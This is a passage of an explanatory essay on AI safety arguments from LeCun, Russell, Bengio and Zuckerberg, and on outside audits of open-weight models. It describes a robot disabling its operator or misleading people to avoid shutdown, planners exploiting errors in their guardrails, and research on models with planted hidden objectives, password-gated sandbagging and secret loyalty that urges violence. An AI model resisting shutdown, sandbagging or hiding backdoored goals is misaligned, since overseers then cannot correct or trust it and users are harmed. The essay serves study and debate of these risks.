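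LeCun had suggested in 2019 that if AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces output such as images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether it looks real. Bengio answered that learned judges tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and train the first network against it, the first network ends up repeating the same kind of output. He added that in a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, researchers use the critic's estimate to make learning steadier rather than as the goal. LeCun's design relies more heavily on the critic, because the cost that the planner minimises includes the critic's forecast.

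Small-scale testing helps with this problem because the critic keeps learning. A robot that drops blunt knives in a laboratory can learn to keep them away from the edge of the counter. But it has no examples of disasters that have never happened, and engineers can't safely stage them all. They could instead make the planner avoid unfamiliar plans. Byrnes saw some promise in that, but he thought the obvious versions would cripple the machine's ability to learn new things and do research.

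### Plans whose danger the world model misses

The world model can undermine a guardrail in a similar way. In the earlier example, the robot had to choose between a slow route around the people and a quick one between them. The world model might predict a risk of only 1% for the quick route when the true risk is 10%.

| | Slow plan | Quick plan, predicted risk 10% | Quick plan, predicted risk 1% |
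|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost with a harm weight of 50 | 5 | 2 + 50 × 0.1 = 7 | 2 + 50 × 0.01 = 2.5 |
| With a constraint of at most 5% risk | allowed | excluded | allowed |

The robot now carries the knife between the people. Both the penalty and the constraint worked as written, but the real risk is still 10%. The engineers would have to raise the harm weight above 300 to make the robot choose the slow route.

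A planner is especially exposed to such errors because it compares so many plans. Suppose the world model makes this mistake for one quick plan in a thousand, independently of the others. A robot that compares two quick plans has about a 0.2% chance of meeting the error. One that compares 10,000 will almost certainly meet it, and will choose an affected plan because the mistake makes that plan score well. Better search can therefore make the robot more dangerous unless the world model also improves.

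Adding a guardrail does not help if it relies on the same faulty prediction. Engineers would need to train the world model on more examples of people moving near knives, or have it estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. LeCun's colleagues tested such planners on robots only later.

### The module that sets the weights

LeCun's paper left the configurator, the module that adjusts the weights in the cost, almost entirely undefined and did not explain how it would learn to adjust the guardrails. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), a forum post from the following month, describes the module as a stand-in for the interactions LeCun didn't want to think about. It also calls the configurator especially critical for alignment, since adjusting the cost is the only way people could change the machine's motives.

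If engineers train the configurator to achieve a low total cost, it can do so by reducing the weight of an inconvenient guardrail. Even when the risk is correctly predicted at 10%, cutting the harm weight from 50 to 10 lowers the quick plan's total from 7 to 3, so the robot takes it. Engineers could instead judge the configurator by fixed weights or prevent it from changing the guardrails. The configurator problem is therefore easier to fix than the others, at least for guardrails that engineers know how to write.

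According to the same post, LeCun's design has a safety advantage. Because the planner explicitly predicts the results of its actions, people could check a plan for catastrophes before the robot carries it out. They would first have to learn to read the world model's representation. Each module would also have to do only its own job. If engineers trained the modules together, the world model or the configurator might influence decisions in ways the plan doesn't show. A powerful enough planner could learn to avoid the checks.

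For these reasons, the post compares future safety work to the testing of self-driving cars. Engineers can understand each component fairly well and still need enormous effort to learn how the components behave together. By a rule of thumb in computing, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much. Every company using powerful systems of this type would have to bear that cost.

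### Would a coffee robot resist shutdown?

The 2019 argument began with an article in *Scientific American*, in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. On the way, a person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person.

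Suppose a failed delivery counts as a loss of 1, and p is the chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected loss is p if it leaves the person alone and 0 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice whenever p is greater than zero, even if the robot neither hates anyone nor fears death.

LeCun replied that people would include safeguards in the objective, just as they put brakes in cars. If disabling the person carries a penalty of h, the robot will leave the person alone as long as h is larger than p, so a modest penalty solves the problem as Russell stated it.

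Zador then argued that killing people would be an odd way for the robot to protect itself, and pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people would not cover this. Russell replied that preventing shutdown was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Engineers could add a penalty for blocking the switch, but the robot might still mislead the person about whether it needs switching off. LeCun's approach works as long as the engineers think of these options before the planner uses them, or can correct the robot afterwards.

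LeCun also argued that the robot would lose its reason for self-preservation once it had delivered the coffee. That holds for a single errand, but a robot with a continuing job, such as running a factory, would keep its reason. He expected goals that are only a means to an end to influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, and cited orangutans, which do not live in groups and show no wish to dominate. In his own planner, however, the weight given to avoiding shutdown depends on how much doing so lowers the planner's cost function, whether or not anyone built in a survival drive. If all else failed, he wrote, a specialised defensive machine with similar computing power would always defeat a rogue one.

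LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Russell thought it was wrong to give machines fixed objectives at all. He wanted them to remain uncertain about what people value and to leave alone anything whose value was unclear. A person reaching for the off switch would then be giving the robot information about its goal. LeCun's robot may treat the same person as an obstacle, because it uses its current objective to score every future, including those in which engineers have changed that objective.

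The philosophical paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to take the means to one of its goals. This argument is about what rationality requires, and a planner that minimises its current formula may protect that formula anyway. The argument also does not apply to Russell's example, in which the robot is switched off while its goal stays the same.

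Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy. Russell had shown that it can be the best strategy, and LeCun and Zador had described cases where it need not be. Bengio came closest to this question when he suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity.

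### The 2023 debate over gradual testing

Bengio had mediated in 2019, but by 2023 he had taken a side. On 22 June that year, in Toronto, he and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* page. Bengio told The Hub beforehand that a machine trying to survive might please or fool people to control its surroundings.

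LeCun told the same interviewer that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He again argued for gradual testing in sandboxes, and added that if developers could not make the machines safe, they wouldn't build them, just as engineers had given up on nuclear-powered cars. At the Munk Debate, Tegmark objected that gradual refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for something as powerful as superhuman AI, according to Video Highlight's summary of the event, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*.

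Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023) explains part of the disagreement with a comparison to city fires. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a whole city, but the fire chief has to take that possibility very seriously, because the fire service is one of the reasons it rarely happens. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected engineers to prevent it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would prevent it. Byrnes thought his main disagreement with LeCun was technical, because LeCun believed he already knew roughly how to build an obedient human-level machine.

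LeCun went further in a 2023 Twitter exchange quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*. He wrote that the worst that could happen was that developers would fail to find a safe design for AI systems and "we won't deploy them". This assumes that an unsafe system will look unsafe in time and that its owner will then give it up. One commenter on the exchange thought the main disagreements were how much warning there would be and whether companies such as Meta would reliably stop.

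The release of ChatGPT gives each side some support. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers had examined the system for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. The testers had missed important faults, but OpenAI could keep improving the system, as LeCun would expect. Small-scale tests are least informative about abilities that small systems lack. For example, a system too simple to deceive its testers will pass a test for deception, but that result reveals little about a more capable successor.

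### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted stronger evidence of safety than testing can provide. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where a complete proof is impossible, the verifier may instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proposal resembles LeCun's in basing a machine's safety on a model of the world and explicit rules. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark are among the paper's co-authors, so it can also be read as a constructive answer to LeCun from several of his opponents.

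LeCun's design has a world model, and its guardrails partly serve as a specification. It has no verifier to show that the robot stays within the permitted risk in every situation the model covers. His planner searches for a plan that scores well on its objectives and stops when it finds one. The proposal also calls for society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation, whereas in LeCun's formula whoever sets the weights decides.

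The verifier can still approve a dangerous plan if the world model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts a 1% risk for the quick route, the verifier may correctly prove that this is below 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to use cautious estimates for anything it cannot predict well. For a person in the kitchen, it could include a range of possible movements rather than a guess that the person will stand still, and the verifier would have to show that the robot is safe for all of them. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors also check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup system if they don't.

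They rank world models by the safety each kind could provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings people cannot read, which is probably where LeCun's would belong. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. The paper also shows how small errors add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

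(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula has the same form as the one LeCun used to argue against language models. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, the proof's guarantee falls to 37%. The real figure may be much higher, because many errors do no harm.

Harm remains difficult to define under the proposal. One of its examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but gives no formula for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to remain understandable. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably would itself need good predictions, so good models must be possible. But that argument does not show that people could inspect such a model. They also expected AI to take over much of the work of writing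 proofs. The later success of language models with long proofs makes the verifier more practical but does not settle what it should prove.

### Scientist AI

In Bengio's own proposal, the most trusted part of the system does not choose actions. In 2019 he had hoped that machines could learn moral objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-wrote in 2025, instead proposes a powerful AI with no goals in the world. This Scientist AI would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how probable an answer or event is, but it would not act on the estimates. The paper presents it as a research plan, without equations.

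Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail on a separate AI agent. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit people have set. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the planner and the guardrails depend on the same world model, so one mistake in that model can lead to errors in both.

Scientist AI would also take account of its own uncertainty by considering several theories. Suppose the kitchen robot's world model predicts a 1% risk for the quick route. Scientist AI gives a 60% probability to a theory that agrees and a 40% probability to another that predicts a 25% risk. Its combined estimate is

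0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 25% = 10.6%

With a limit of 5%, it would block the plan. LeCun's system could also consider several possible futures, but his proposal did not include this kind of independent check.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system trained only to predict might still begin to influence events, just as a published election forecast can affect the election. They suggest asking Scientist AI to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of real-world events, so that it could not improve its score by making its predictions come true. They expect more computing power to make it safer, because its training has a single best solution that a larger system should approach more closely. LeCun's planner lacks this property, because more computing power also helps it find mistakes in its guardrails.

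An agent controlled by Scientist AI could still search for harmful actions whose risk that system underestimates. Getting past a second model as well as its own would be harder, but repeated refusals might teach the agent where the second model is weak. People would still have to define harm and choose how much risk to allow. The check also has no effect on agents that aren't connected to it.

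## Zuckerberg's case that open weights make AI safer, 2023 to 2024

Zuckerberg's remedy applied to existing models, and Meta adopted it in steps. In February 2023 the company gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked them a week later, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. That July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and let most businesses use them. On 23 July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1, including those of the largest version, Meta's most capable model at the time. Training Llama 3.1 took 39.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, about twelve times as many as Llama 2 needed on slower chips.

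On the same day, Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models would be safer than closed ones.

### The argument of the letter

Zuckerberg opened the letter with the history of Linux, a free operating system that programmers around the world improved until it overtook its closed rivals. He expected Llama to take the same path and become the standard that other developers build on. He turned to safety later in the letter, starting with a distinction between unintentional and intentional harms.

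Zuckerberg's everyday example of unintentional harm was bad health advice. He also counted loss of control as unintentional harm, citing the worry that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal to the point of harming humanity.

Zuckerberg wrote that unintentional harm covered most worries about AI, including most of "the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity". He argued that open models should be much safer in this respect because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized", and that open-source software had been more secure for the same reason. He also recommended Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta supplied for screening requests and answers. The rest of his safety argument was about intentional harm. He devoted only a few sentences to loss of control, and they depended almost entirely on the comparison with software.

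Zuckerberg argued that greater computing power would protect against criminals and other small groups. If everybody has similar models, whoever has more chips can do more with those models, so "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". He called this a balance of power and cited Meta's social networks, where the company's AI catches attackers who have weaker systems. He thought closing models would not keep them from states such as China, because spies would steal them anyway. He preferred to keep American AI ahead through open development.

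### Whether reviewers can see the flaw

The idea behind the comparison is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Programmers call it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. LeCun had already endorsed a version of it at the end of October 2023, as governments prepared for an AI safety summit in Britain, by signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* along with Joelle Pineau of Meta and more than 1,800 others. The signatories granted that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but held that the same is true of closed technology and that public scrutiny "makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They gave no data for this. They also acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open models.

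Scrutiny makes a program safer only if reviewers can see the flaw, someone looks for it, a fix exists, and users install the fix.

Suppose a programmer hides an instruction in an ordinary program to delete the owner's files on 1 January. Anyone who reads the code in July can see the line and work out what it will do. A developer could also train an AI agent to do the same, but the rule would be spread across billions of weights, and a reviewer who ran the agent in July would see nothing wrong. To catch it, the reviewer would have to think of testing that date or find traces of the rule in the weights.

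Reviewers can still do much more with published weights than with a chat window. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that several kinds of safety research need the weights. Closed providers also retire models regularly, so other researchers can't repeat experiments on them, and their safety filters can make some studies impossible. But few developers publish the training data, and without it researchers may be unable to tell whether a model learned a bias from the data, or whether it did well on a test because it had seen the answers in training.

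### How many people would have to look

The benefit of having many reviewers depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If each of n reviewers independently has a probability p of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 reviewers each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 99.3%. Linus's law works best in cases like this. But if the flaw appears only on a rare cue, such as a particular date combined with a particular task, and each reviewer has a one-in-a-million chance of trying that cue, the chance that any of the 500 finds the flaw is only 0.05%.

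| Chance per reviewer | Chance that 500 reviewers find the flaw | Reviewers needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 4.6 million |

The formula overstates the chance that the crowd finds a flaw, because real reviewers are not independent. Many run the same published tests. If the 500 worked in ten groups whose members always succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten separate chances, and the probability of finding even the easy flaw would fall from 99.3% to 9.6%.

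Outsiders can also test closed models by sending them prompts, and a popular chatbot has far more users than most open models have reviewers. The stronger argument for open weights is therefore that they raise each reviewer's chance of finding a flaw. A researcher who has the weights can search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour instead of guessing them. If that improved each reviewer's odds from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 500 reviewers would succeed would rise from 0.05% to 39%. Experiments are needed to show how much such methods help, and researchers have since run many on open models.

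Seger and colleagues, who opposed releasing some future models openly, accepted part of this case. They thought a developer could get much of the benefit of open release for simple faults, such as an interface glitch, by paying outsiders to report them. They considered open release most useful for complex safety problems, where nobody knows in advance what to look for and a large and varied group of researchers may notice more. But they suggested that developers could get some of this benefit through alternatives such as giving independently chosen auditors privileged access or releasing a model in stages.

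### Repairing the flaw and installing the repair

A patch for ordinary software usually removes a fault completely, but Seger and colleagues argue that AI models are harder to repair. Researchers often can't tell which part of a model causes a behaviour. Some faults come from the training data. A model that produces its answers partly at random may also still give a bad one occasionally after developers have trained it not to.

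Outsiders can fix some faults in an open model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), mentions a company that builds an online therapy chatbot from an open model. The company could add filters for harmful mental health content that the original developer had never considered. But fixing a fault from pre-training may require training a new model. Volunteers can rewrite any part of Linux, but the community depended on Meta for this kind of repair to Llama 3.1, because very few organisations could repeat the 39.3 million hours of computing behind it and Meta did not publish the training data.

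Once a repair exists, users have to install it. Seger and colleagues write that even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on a program fail to apply updates more often than not. Some don't know their version is old, and sometimes the new one doesn't work with their other software. AI users may also not want the update, because a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do, whereas a software update normally protects the person who installs it. An artist who uses an image generator for nude figures, for example, has a reason to keep the version that still draws them.

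Many users also run altered copies. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned Llama on its own records, and Meta then publishes a version that corrects a flaw. The hospital's model still has the flaw until its engineers fine-tune and test the new version. Meta may not know the hospital's model exists. Old copies also keep circulating because people can pass them directly to one another. The French company Mistral first released one of its models this way, through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

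For common harms, a fix is still valuable if only some organisations install it. If 1,000 organisations run a model that gives bad health advice and 99% of them install the fix, the advice does much less damage. But if the flaw could lead a model to escape human control, the ten organisations that didn't install the fix might be enough to cause a disaster.

Seger and colleagues draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps defenders more when attackers would have found the weakness anyway and a fix is easy to make and distribute. Software often meets these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that advanced AI would meet them less often. But Seger and colleagues stress that the balance varies from model to model and that better defences could change it.

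Like LeCun's trial and error, Linus's law assumes that people can still act after the first failure, which is reasonable for bad health advice but not for the worst cases of loss of control. Wide release may also make a first failure more likely, since the formula for reviewers applies to accidents too. If 10,000 developers each modified a model and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one such accident would be 63%. These figures are illustrative, and the risk per developer may have been practically zero for the models of 2024. Zuckerberg expected the risk to remain small. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he did not think a runaway case was particularly likely, because the supply of chips and energy limits how fast AI can improve.

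### Larger institutions and smaller attackers

Patel also asked how having open models would stop someone from using one to cause mayhem. Zuckerberg answered with the example of computer security, where an AI that can find weaknesses in software would be like a hacker who travels back a year or two in time, knowing every hole discovered since. He argued that open-source software lets banks, hospitals and governments all close such holes quickly, and that an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one.

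Patel objected that biological weapons might not work like that. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training data, and agreed that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if no other AI was there to balance them. His argument is strongest where attack and defence both happen in software, as with spam or fake accounts. It is weaker for biological weapons, because having more chips than the attacker isn't enough to cure a new disease.

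Even in computer security, having more chips may not decide the outcome. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost about $4 an hour. An attacker may need only a few useful answers, and a defender has to deal with every weakness because a single overlooked one can let an attacker in. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless expected AI to help defenders find vulnerabilities, since defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them before an attacker does. They said this assumed that defenders would invest in the tools and continue to have the best ones.

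Zuckerberg's plan also has a problem if the model itself is out of control, because the defenders may be using the same model. Kapoor and colleagues compared dependence on one model to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that put huge numbers of computers at risk because the computers used similar processors. They expected open weights to reduce the problem, since people would adapt the models in different ways. NTIA agreed but warned that one very popular open model could bring the dependence back. Zuckerberg wanted an open model to become the standard. If Llama ignored instructions in some rare situation, the defenders' versions might do the same, and extra computing power would only let the defenders run more copies of the faulty model.

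### How much risk a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the additional risk compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. By this standard, even a long list of harmful things that open models do is not enough to show that releasing a model makes the world more dangerous. A language model may describe a dangerous virus accurately, but so do public websites. Zuckerberg used the same baseline in his letter when he suggested comparing a model's help with what a person could quickly find through a search engine.

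Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such an assessment. Researchers should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increased risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

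They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in early 2024 for tools that find software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had similar tools. They found the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and some of the models were small enough to run on a phone.

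The 25 authors included Pineau and others who had signed the Mozilla statement, but their analysis doesn't support Zuckerberg's claim about loss of control because it covers only deliberate misuse. In a footnote they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and they note that their method can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Applying it to loss of control would mean starting from the risk that a closed model escapes its operator too, adding the danger from copies that the developer can't monitor or switch off, and subtracting the benefit of any flaws that outsiders find and repair. Kapoor and colleagues didn't estimate the added danger or the benefit.

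The American government faced the same lack of evidence. President Biden ordered a report on open weights in October 2023, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before publishing it on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. The report concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and be ready to act. It also proposed watching the best closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to gain similar abilities within months or years.

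NTIA accepted much of the case for scrutiny, writing that more people could examine open models and that independent auditors could check developers' safety claims. It also recognised a problem with waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and might prove an ability dangerous only after a developer has released a model that has it.

The official definition of the models the NTIA report covers includes those that could evade human control through deception. But among public safety risks, NTIA assessed only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks in detail. Its advice not to restrict open weights therefore rested much more on its views of misuse and competition than of loss of control.

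### General intelligence and the exception Zuckerberg allowed

Open release became more controversial when Zuckerberg extended it to AI that did not exist yet. In January 2024 he announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, and make it open source. He wanted it "as widely available as we responsibly can", according to Information Age's *Zuckerberg announces plans for human level AI*. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who advised the United Nations on AI, called the idea "really very scary" and thought a company was irresponsible even to suggest it. She expected general intelligence to be many years away, which would leave time for regulation, but she also said the work was urgent, according to Futurism's *Really very scary*. She said she feared misuse, and Zuckerberg's only available answer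 to that was his argument about larger institutions.

In April, Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not committed Meta to releasing everything it built. He said the company would keep a model closed if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that release would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, but said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour, whatever that behaviour was.

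That test is difficult to apply to an open model. Patel pointed out that users can undo fine-tuning, and Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try. Users can also remove filters. Seger and colleagues note that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code, and a developer who uses Llama can leave out Llama Guard. So a mitigation that works for the people who keep it may still give Meta little reason to consider the release safe.

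Patel then described a case closer to loss of control, in which a model in training lies to its developers because it thinks they aren't watching. Zuckerberg wondered how anyone would tell deception from hallucination, when a model confidently states something false. He said the deception that worried him most was people using AI to spread misinformation. He added that Meta released models openly partly so that many outsiders would study their behaviour, and that it would consider their findings before deciding on the next release. This argument is more modest than the one in his letter. Outside scrutiny of one model can improve the decision about its successor, even if nobody can repair the copies already in circulation. But the scrutiny helps only if the older model shows signs of the problem.

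Zuckerberg did not say who besides Meta would judge whether a model fell under the exception, or what evidence would settle the question. The exception grew more important in 2025, when Meta narrowed its promise of openness.

### Openness and Meta's business

Critics suspected that safety was not the main reason for publishing the weights. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), some thought Meta had come late to the AI race and wanted to spoil the market for its rivals by giving a powerful model away. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, said in GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* that open release "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta", because the company can use improvements that outsiders make.

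In the letter, Zuckerberg openly gave commercial reasons for releasing Llama. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". He complained about Apple's rules for iPhone apps and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected Meta to benefit from tools that others would build around Llama.

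The licence also protected Meta's interests. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission to use Llama 2, which in practice affected only Meta's largest competitors. Nobody could use the model's outputs to train other language models. Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* quotes him accusing Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry to follow his lead". The article also compares openness at Meta to privacy at Apple, as a selling point that sets a company's products apart.

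The safety argument could be right even though Meta had a commercial motive for making it. Many signatories of the Mozilla statement had nothing to gain from Llama, and competitors who kept their weights private had commercial reasons to call open models dangerous. But Meta's motive makes outside review a less reliable safeguard, because reviewers can examine a new model only if Meta publishes it, and in 2024 nothing obliged the company to keep publishing once openness no longer helped its business.

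## What outside researchers have found by studying open models, 2023 to 2026

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter cited the history of software to support the claim that scrutiny makes open models safer. Researchers have since tested parts of that claim on open models, very often on Meta's Llama 3.3. In some experiments, access to the weights helped them find hidden behaviour, and in others it made no difference or hindered the search. Researchers had planted most of the flaws they were looking for.

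### Reading a model's activations

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and the activations, the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Auditors can use these to calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, while black-box testers have to estimate it from many attempts. The paper acknowledged that some black-box methods were competitive with white-box methods when used on language models, and later experiments supported this.

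Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained open models from Google and Meta to keep secrets. One version of Google's Gemma learned to give advice suited to a woman but, when asked directly, said it had no information about the user's gender. While the model was producing that denial, tools that translate activations into words picked up strong signals for "female". The researchers also asked a smaller AI model to guess the secret, and it guessed right more often when it was given the output of such tools.

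The researchers got better results with a simpler method, which was to write the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. The guessing model also had help, since it was told what kind of secret to look for and, in the gender test, had only two answers to choose from. The experiment shows that activations can reveal a secret, but an auditor who didn't suspect one might never have looked.

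*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which four teams of human auditors examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. The fourth team had neither and failed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed to the others' success.

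### How much the weights add to an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to measure that contribution. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or arguing against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

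The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits using ordinary chat. The researchers then added one tool at a time. Five of the tools read or altered the audited model's activations, so an auditor needs the weights to use them. Their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate with tools that need the weights |
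|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

In the best case, the tools led to about seven more successes in every hundred audits. In the two hardest cases they made the results worse, partly because the agent followed false leads the tools produced. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

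Some results were better than the averages suggest. In one group of models, the agent discovered the bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can name, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The tool showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. On the same models, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with a tool that needed no activations.

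That tool was also the best overall, with a success rate of 58%. It uses a second AI model to write many different texts, which the model under investigation continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues count this as a black-box method, but a company may not let its customers use a model this way. Cywiński and colleagues likewise class some of their prompting methods as non-standard. Anyone who runs a copy of an open model can use all these methods, so the table probably understates what open weights contribute.

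None of these experiments led Meta to repair Llama, because the researchers had put the flaws there themselves. But Meta's release gave them a capable model to experiment on, and auditors can apply the resulting methods to closed models too. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with a similar benefit for safety research. This is a good argument for open weights, though it differs from Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux.

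Casper and colleagues' example of a quick repair is OpenAI's reversal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

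### Hidden behaviour that auditors missed

Auditors who have a model's weights can still fail badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, or hid an ability during testing, by doing worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

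The second team spent 160 hours looking for the sandbagging models. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their activations, but it judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. A method that looked for signs of deception in the activations flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the double negatives also triggered it, so the team didn't know when to trust it. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, the team had two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

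When the auditors trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned. Some models that were not sandbagging improved too, so the method is better at measuring what a model can do than at proving that it was sandbagging. Anyone can use it on a model with open weights. Zuckerberg's promise to keep a model closed if it showed a qualitatively new ability depends on such measurements, but outsiders can make them only after release unless Meta gives them the weights early.

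The contest involved one team of auditors and very few models, so it can't provide a general failure rate. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran more tests on a different flaw. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 model to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. When the user's views were harmless or favoured a different politician, the models almost always behaved like ordinary assistants.

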